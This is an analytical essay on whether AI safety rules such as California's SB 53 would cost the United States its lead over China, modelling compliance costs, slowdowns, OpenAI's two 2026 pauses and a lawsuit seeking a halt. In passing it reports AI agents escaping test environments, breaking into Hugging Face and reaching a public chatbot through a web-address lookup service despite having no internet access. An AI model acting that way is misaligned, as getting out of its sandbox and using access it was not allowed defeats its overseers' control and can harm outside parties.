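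Zhang cites the Financial Times' judgment that the episode deeply affected European companies' thinking, even though Washington later lifted the order. At that month's G7 summit, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that if America could turn models off overnight, it would hurt the AI companies as well as their European customers. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* advised other countries to ensure businesses could easily switch to non-American models running on non-American data centres, but still called it "far wiser to depend on America than on China".

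It is hard to say how many purchases the order changed. Chinese models had already taken the weekly lead on OpenRouter in early May, five weeks before the order. Floxy probably also switched before June, because it chose DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek replaced with V4 in April 2026. Price was clearly attracting customers already, and the order seems to have added to that trend.

European buyers are also wary of Chinese suppliers. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, wrote in August that Chinese open models were more attractive to Europe than ever, but according to Zhang she also warned that Europe could not depend on them. Hodge (2026) reports in *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* that regulators worry about companies exposing themselves to serious risks without realising it. A company that downloads a model's weights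 avoids one of the main risks, since nobody in Beijing or Washington can switch off its copy, but it still has to check for itself whether the model is safe.

Europe's experience therefore supports a narrower version of the argument, that customers value a supplier who won't suddenly disappear. A safety law can help with that if it sets out in advance what developers must do and what happens if they don't. But it can also add to customers' worries if it lets a regulator withdraw a model, as the European Commission can. The state laws did not cause the June shutdown and could not have prevented it. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that such controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, and that Washington has put its own AI industry at risk by using them.

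### Keeping model weights away from thieves

Protecting model weights from theft is the clearest case of a safety measure that also helps a country compete. A Chinese laboratory that stole the weights of an unreleased American model would immediately have that model's abilities without paying to train it. The laboratory would still need many chips to serve the model to customers, and it would fall behind again when the next American model came out. But a single theft could shorten the American lead by more than years of paperwork would.

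SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from outsiders and their own staff. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls it the strictest AI cybersecurity regulation and notes that the precautions that stop an AI from hacking its way out also keep spies from hacking in. Theft by staff is a real concern. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with taking more than 500 confidential files while secretly working with Chinese companies. The files concerned Google's AI chips and data centres rather than model weights, but weights are also stored as files that staff could copy.

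The security duty may not add much, since developers already have strong reasons to protect their most valuable property. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and commitments on frontier AI, some of them voluntary, and found security measures in all but one. The exception was Anthropic's proposal for legislators, and CSIS found the omission surprising given how much model weights are worth. Trump's AI Action Plan also warns of malicious actors stealing advanced technology.

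There is still a case for making security a legal duty. If a thief takes a model to China, the developer loses some of its sales, but the country may lose part of its lead and its military advantage. A company that counts only its own losses will spend less on security than would be best for the country. SB 53 addresses this only weakly because it sets no minimum security standard. A developer could comply by publishing and following a plan that would stop ordinary criminals but not a foreign intelligence service.

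That gap matters a good deal when the thief may be a government. In the RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) listed 38 ways to attack a developer and defined five levels of protection. They concluded that the top level, which could defeat most high-priority operations by the most capable states, was not yet possible, and that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it. A disclosure law cannot provide that help. The EU's rules go a little further than California's by requiring an "adequate" level of protection for the model and the hardware it runs on.

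Even with perfect security, Chinese developers could learn from a model's answers once it is on sale, and they could read American research. Alexander mentions that safety advocates also support chips that report their location, which would help the government catch smugglers. This measure might do more for the American lead than anything in SB 53, but none of the four laws includes it.

### Would American rules slow China too?

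The ChinaTechNews article summarises an unattributed analysis from September 2026 that compared the United States to a speedboat and China to the water skier behind it. If the boat slows down, so does the skier. According to the analysis, Chinese developers rely on distillation from American models, so tighter American regulation would slow China's access to the latest advances.

*America First*, an essay in the newsletter mtslive, develops the same idea more cautiously. Its author asks whether the United States could slow AI progress everywhere by slowing its own public models, without a treaty. The author admits that the evidence is mostly "a few interesting tweets" and says someone should measure how much of each foreign release depends on American models.

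That share determines how well the argument works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States is six months ahead and both countries are advancing at the same speed. A rule then slows American progress by 10%:

months of lead lost per month = 0.10 × (1 − share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress)

If Chinese developers don't depend on American progress at all, they catch up in five years. If half their progress depends on it, they catch up in ten years, and if all of it does, they never catch up. So a slowdown harms the United States less the more Chinese developers depend on American progress. It still doesn't help the United States, because the American lead doesn't grow in any of these cases.

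Nobody knows the true share, but it is probably far from both 0% and 100%. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese laboratories, says they have stayed close to American ones by exploiting loopholes in export controls and extracting innovations from American models. The China researcher Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that distillation doesn't fully explain their progress, because their published papers contain genuine innovations that American researchers recognise.

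Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how a laboratory can keep up with rivals that have ten times its computing power. Its author guesses that learning from stronger models makes the gap several times smaller but doesn't close it. Copying rivals' methods also helps. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. But a laboratory that copies an idea still needs perhaps three months for a new training run.

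If American progress slowed, Chinese AI companies could move some of their chips from copying to original research. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), a collection of expert interviews, the economist Martin Chorzempa says that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can piggyback on American work on alignment and security. He also thinks they are more serious about building human-level AI than most people believe.

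The argument looks stronger for rules that delay a model's release but not the research behind it. The blog Noahpinion points out that Anthropic finished training the original Mythos in January 2026 but held it back over cybersecurity concerns until a limited preview in April. Anthropic's researchers had been using the model since February, before Chinese developers could distil its answers, and a delay like that can lengthen the real American lead. However, Anthropic delayed the release voluntarily, without a threshold law requiring it.

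This argument offers little support for the current laws. Their supporters usually tell critics that SB 53 barely delays American releases, but if that is true, it can barely delay Chinese developers either. The argument better supports a stricter rule, such as a mandatory waiting period before release, though such a rule would also have greater drawbacks.

In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls the common belief that China wouldn't choose to slow down "complete BS". Chinese officials call for more oversight, and China's ambassador to the United Nations asked the Security Council in September 2026 for a global framework with "institutional guardrails". But a country can call for global rules without offering to slow down first. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts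 who saw the American debate about slowing down as another way to contain China. Those experts are unlikely to treat American restraint as a friendly signal.

### Modest rules now or harsh ones later

Governments often overreact after a disaster. Alexander compares a future AI accident to the September 11 attacks, which permanently changed aviation, and suggests that even a small accident could cause a panic. He thinks safety rules would probably be worth it if they halved the chance of a near-term catastrophe and added 1% to the cost of training.

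Suppose safety rules delay American laboratories by a week, and a government panicked by an accident would stop new releases for six months, or 26 weeks. On average, the rules would save at least as much time as they take if they cut the chance of such a shutdown by about four percentage points or more. Halving the risk would be enough only if it started at about 8% or higher. This rough calculation leaves out the harm from the accident itself, and preventing that harm is the main reason for having safety rules.

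The premise about governments is fairly sound. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described Congress as divided and inactive, and thought significant safety legislation unlikely before a major incident. Congress would probably write a cruder law in the weeks after a disaster than it would with time to deliberate. The government's hurried June order was blunt even though no accident had happened. As Rasser's title suggests, Washington had few options between doing nothing and shutting the models down.

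But SB 53 had been in force for more than five months by then, and it didn't stop the federal government from acting. There is also no evidence yet that publishing safety frameworks makes accidents less likely. OpenAI had a framework when its agents broke into Hugging Face that summer. Afterwards, OpenAI's leaders called for a stronger SB 53. This gives the argument some support, because people could propose amending an existing law instead of demanding a ban.

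A country's safety rules do not always protect its industry from the reaction to an accident abroad. Germany regulated its nuclear reactors strictly, yet its government shut eight of the country's 17 reactors in 2011 after the Fukushima accident in Japan. An accident involving a Chinese open-weight model could cause a similar reaction in the United States, even if American developers had carefully followed their own rules.

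## How strict would a rule have to be to cost the United States its lead?

A rule would probably have to slow American AI research by about a tenth, year after year, to threaten a lead of three to eight months. A rule that delayed only public releases would have to delay them by months. The compute-threshold laws now in force appear to do neither. These estimates come from a simple model, which readers can rerun with different inputs.

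### Rules that cost money

Alexander's essay in Astral Codex Ten starts from an American advantage of ten to one in computing power and asks how much of it compliance would use up:

advantage after the rule = A × (1 − c)

A rule that requires spending 2% of the training budget on compliance reduces an advantage of 10 to 9.8. If compliance takes 10% of the budget, the advantage falls to 9.

The fivefold yearly growth in training compute converts this loss into months, as it did for chip advantages:

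months lost = 12 × log(1 / (1 − c)) / log(5)

| Share of training budget spent on compliance | Advantage of 10 becomes | Time lost, once |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 | 5 days |
| 10% | 9.0 | 24 days |
| 33% | 6.7 | 3 months |
| 55% | 4.5 | 6 months |

Compliance would therefore have to take more than half of the training budget to eliminate a six-month lead, and a third to eliminate a three-month lead. If Anthropic's $21.6 million in the worked example came entirely out of a $3.5 billion training run, it would take 0.6% of the budget and set the company back about a day and a half.

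Alexander considers what would happen if his estimate were ten times too low and there were ten such rules. Ten rules that each reduced the remaining advantage by 10% would cut it from 10 to 3.5 and shorten the lead by about eight months. He accepts that losses on this scale might decide a close race, but he compares them with the effect of chip exports. By the same formula, chip sales to China that cut the advantage from 10 to 2 would shorten the lead by a full year.

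The formula assumes that every dollar spent on compliance comes out of the budget for chips. A company that is short of chips rather than money could pay for both, so it would lose less than the formula implies. A company whose engineers spend their time answering auditors could lose more, in the form of delays.

### Rules that cost time

A fixed delay before each public release shortens the public lead only once, by the length of the delay, as long as research on the next model continues.

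Slower research does more damage because the loss accumulates. If a rule cuts the pace of American research by a share s and the rival's pace doesn't change, the lead lasts for:

months until the lead is gone = lead in months / s

| Slowdown in American research | Six-month lead lasts | Three-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 months | 300 months |
| 5% | 120 months | 60 months |
| 10% | 60 months | 30 months |
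| 30% | 20 months | 10 months |
| 100% (a halt) | 6 months | 3 months |

The effect of a 30-day review depends on whether a laboratory can work on its next generation of models while it waits. Suppose each generation takes four months of research. If the review delays only the release, the country loses one month of public lead. If the laboratory can't start on the next generation until the review ends, it does four months of work every five months. That 20% slowdown would erase a six-month lead in two and a half years.

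All these times get longer if China learns from the United States. If half of Chinese progress depends on American progress, each lead lasts twice as long.

### If AI speeds up its own development

AI already does a growing share of AI research, so progress may accelerate, which would make a lead of a few months more valuable. If the pace of progress doubled every six months in both countries, a country six months ahead would be advancing twice as fast as its rival at any given date. Delaying the leading country by one month would reduce that to about 1.8 times as fast.

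But acceleration also shortens the race, which gives a slowdown less time to use up the lead. Suppose the leader would need R months to reach some important level of ability without the rule, and the rival is L months behind. The rival will get there in R + L months. The rule stretches the leader's time to R / (1 − s), so the leader still arrives first if:

s < L / (R + L)

A small but permanent slowdown is more likely to erase a country's lead when the goal is further away. If the goal is two years away, a country with a six-month lead can absorb a slowdown of up to 20%, and a country with a three-month lead can absorb up to 11%. If the goal is five years away, the limits fall to 9% and 5%. These limits hold however sharply progress accelerates, as long as both countries follow the same path and the rule slows the leader by the same percentage throughout.

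A rule could also directly delay the use of AI in research. The proposals in Lorica's article would do this by requiring three to nine months of public use before a laboratory could use a model in its own research. If Chinese laboratories are six months behind and have no such rule, a six-month wait would give researchers in both countries tools of the same quality at about the same time, and a nine-month wait would give Chinese researchers those tools first. Lorica doubts that such a rule would work, because public use may not reveal the risks of giving a model access to a laboratory's own systems.

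### From disclosure to a halt

The table ranks measures roughly by strictness and applies the model to a six-month lead. Several of the waiting times are assumptions.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it holds up | Effect on a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | In force in California | A release, if the transparency report is late | About a day and a half, once |
| Yearly outside audit | Illinois, from 2028 | Nothing directly | Lasts 26 years even if each audit stops all research for a week |
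| 30-day review before release | Federal and voluntary | Public release | Public lead falls to five months |
| Licence to release a model | No frontier law requires one | Public release | Public lead shrinks by the length of the wait |
| Licence to train each generation, taking two months | No frontier law requires one | Research | Gone in 18 months |
| Halt to new models | Sought in a lawsuit | Research and release | Gone in 6 months |

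The 30-day federal review could delay a model's public release by more than 30 days, because trusted partners get the model before the public does. If every developer had taken part, the 90-day period in the May draft would have halved a six-month public lead and erased a three-month one, although the laboratories could have kept using their models in-house.

The effect of licensing varies widely, depending on what the licence is for and how long officials take. China's filing regime works much like a licence to release, and some companies waited months under it while their research continued. An American licence to train would harm the lead much more. In the table's example, a laboratory does four months of research in every six, which cuts its pace by a third.

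OpenAI has itself proposed a requirement between an audit and a licence. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The developer would lose little time if it wrote the documents while preparing the run, but the requirement would become a licence to train if an official had to approve them.

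### The lawsuit that seeks a halt

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

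The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court order a business to stop unlawful practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they accuse the companies of five such practices, including building AI that improves itself and developing superintelligence. No court had ruled on the claims when that article appeared the next day. The case doesn't depend on a compute threshold. Much of it is based on the companies' own warnings, which Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes at length, and on the summer's incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments.

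If the nonprofits won everything they asked for, the United States would lose its lead, and the competitiveness argument would be correct on that point. The five companies include the developers of the best American models, and none of the defendants is Chinese. A six-month lead would last about six months, or somewhat longer if Chinese laboratories slowed down without new American models to learn from. Amazon could keep developing models because the nonprofits didn't sue it, but on Raschka's measure its Ergo model is about three months behind Moonshot's best.

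A halt that both countries observed would instead keep the lead where it was. Alexander points out that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one, and that the campaign group Pause AI mainly asks for a treaty that China would also sign. A California court can't order a mutual halt, because its injunction would bind only the American side.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its own work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, which gives a rough idea of how long a serious safety delay lasts.

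After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It announced the pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI also had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's internal policy had committed it to pausing development at that level of ability, and calls this its first pause over safety.

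The second pause began after an agent escaped again on September 20. It was supposed to have no internet access but sent questions to a public chatbot through a service that looks up web addresses. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that OpenAI had stopped running its most capable models altogether until it had strengthened its systems. The pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

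The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If they had stopped all of OpenAI's research, the company would have lost about 25 days, roughly 18 times the estimated effect of compliance costs. If every American laboratory lost that much time every year, a six-month lead would last a little over seven years. Neither pause stopped all research, though the largest run was on hold for more than two weeks.

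The financial cost was probably large too. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI had $6.7 billion in revenue and a $12.3 billion operating loss in the second quarter, which means it was spending about $209 million a day. If the pauses wasted a tenth of that spending for 25 days, they cost around $520 million, or 24 times the yearly compliance cost in the worked example for Anthropic.

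Some of the new safeguards have ongoing costs. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. If that applied to all the compute behind a new model, it would reduce a ten-to-one advantage to 8.3 to one and shorten the lead by about six weeks. The true figure must be lower because OpenAI doesn't monitor everything, but even a quarter of that effect would exceed the direct cost of the state laws.

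No regulator ordered OpenAI to delay Astra. A White House official said the company had volunteered the plan, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A law requiring a pause in the same circumstances would have added no delay, because the company stopped anyway. SB 53 may have strengthened OpenAI's commitment, but a developer can still rewrite its framework. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them.

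The pauses also show why a delay can be hard for outsiders to see. Sam Altman said in August that OpenAI still expected to launch a new model soon but that the pause would affect later releases. 刘 notes that some people online suspected safety had become an excuse for a training run that was going badly, and outsiders can't easily tell a safety pause from a troubled run.

A pause by one company reduces the country's lead less than a rule that binds them all. While OpenAI was waiting, Anthropic and Google could continue, so the American lead would shrink only if OpenAI was ahead of both, and then only until one of them caught up. This may be one reason companies want to slow down together. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) reports that in August there was no formal agreement to do so, though several AI leaders had endorsed a common body to test frontier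 models. By October Altman was taking employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* describes how hard it would be to get every developer to agree. An agreement among American companies alone would affect the national lead in the same way as a law.

### When the claim becomes plausible

A 10% slowdown equals stopping all research for more than five weeks every year. It would end a three-month lead in two and a half years and a six-month lead in five. If a rule slowed research that much, the claim that it hands the lead to China would deserve to be taken seriously, even by people who think the rule is worth it.

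The current state laws could erase the United States' lead only if complying with them took up a great deal of uncounted staff time. In a laboratory with 5,000 staff, each of the 20 compliance staff in the worked example would have to take up the full time of 25 colleagues. The companies or their competitors would almost certainly notice a loss that large.

But small rules could add up. Ten rules that each slowed research by 1% would together slow it by almost 10%, even though nobody had voted for a slowdown that large. Existing laws overlap too much to add up this way, but new federal duties might add to the burden. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and Swenson reports that they stress the need to regulate AI.

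The most important factor is whether a rule delays research or only releases, because that determines whether the loss happens once or keeps growing. The length of the lead is second, since a rule that is tolerable with an eight-month lead would use up a three-month lead in less than half the time. China's dependence on American models and the timing of the rule also matter. Alexander accepts that worries about China could become a good reason to oppose safety rules if much stricter ones arrived just as China solved its chip shortage, which he expects to happen in the 2030s.

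### If the first to get there wins everything

Some people think even a day and a half is too much. They expect self-improving AI to give the first country that builds it a decisive and permanent advantage, so anything that raises the chance of coming second does enormous expected harm. Krishnan writes in Strange Loop Canon that "losing is forever" if AI becomes something like a god. If AI turns out to be useful but ordinary, he thinks a country that loses the race ends up like Europe, which he considers "not that bad".

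Krishnan gives little weight to the second possibility. He identifies five factors that would decide the outcome, and notes that if each could take four values, there would be 1,024 possible futures. The argument for avoiding every delay applies in only some of them.

Even in a race with a permanent winner, a short delay changes the outcome only if the American lead at the finish would have been shorter than the delay. Suppose that lead is equally likely to be anything from zero to 12 months. A two-week delay would then turn a win into a loss about 4% of the time, and a delay of a day and a half about 0.4% of the time. These invented odds are small, but even a 0.4% chance of permanent defeat is worth a lot of effort to avoid.

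The same reasoning applies to accidents, though. If AI is powerful enough for one country to win forever, losing control of it could also be permanent, so small changes in that risk matter too. The nonprofits' complaint cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as putting the risk that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. If the two outcomes were equally bad, a rule that reduced that risk to 24.6% would make up for a 0.4-percentage-point increase in the chance of losing the race.

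Coming first may also not be decisive. A reader of Krishnan's essay argued that a country could be a million times ahead in ability but only a few months ahead in time. If its rival's AI then began to improve itself faster, the rival would eventually overtake the leader. For example, suppose the leader's AI doubles in ability every six months, and the rival's AI starts six months later but doubles every five. The rival catches up three years after the leader began. The reader admitted that the leader might use its lead to shut the rival out, for instance by buying up all the chips, but thought that proof of superintelligence would make other laboratories speed up.

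Such a race would also depend on what laboratories can do in private. A company that has to wait 30 days to release a model can spend those days using it to build the next one. The winner-takes-all argument is therefore a weak argument against a review before release, and a much stronger one against a licence to train or a limit on using new models for research.
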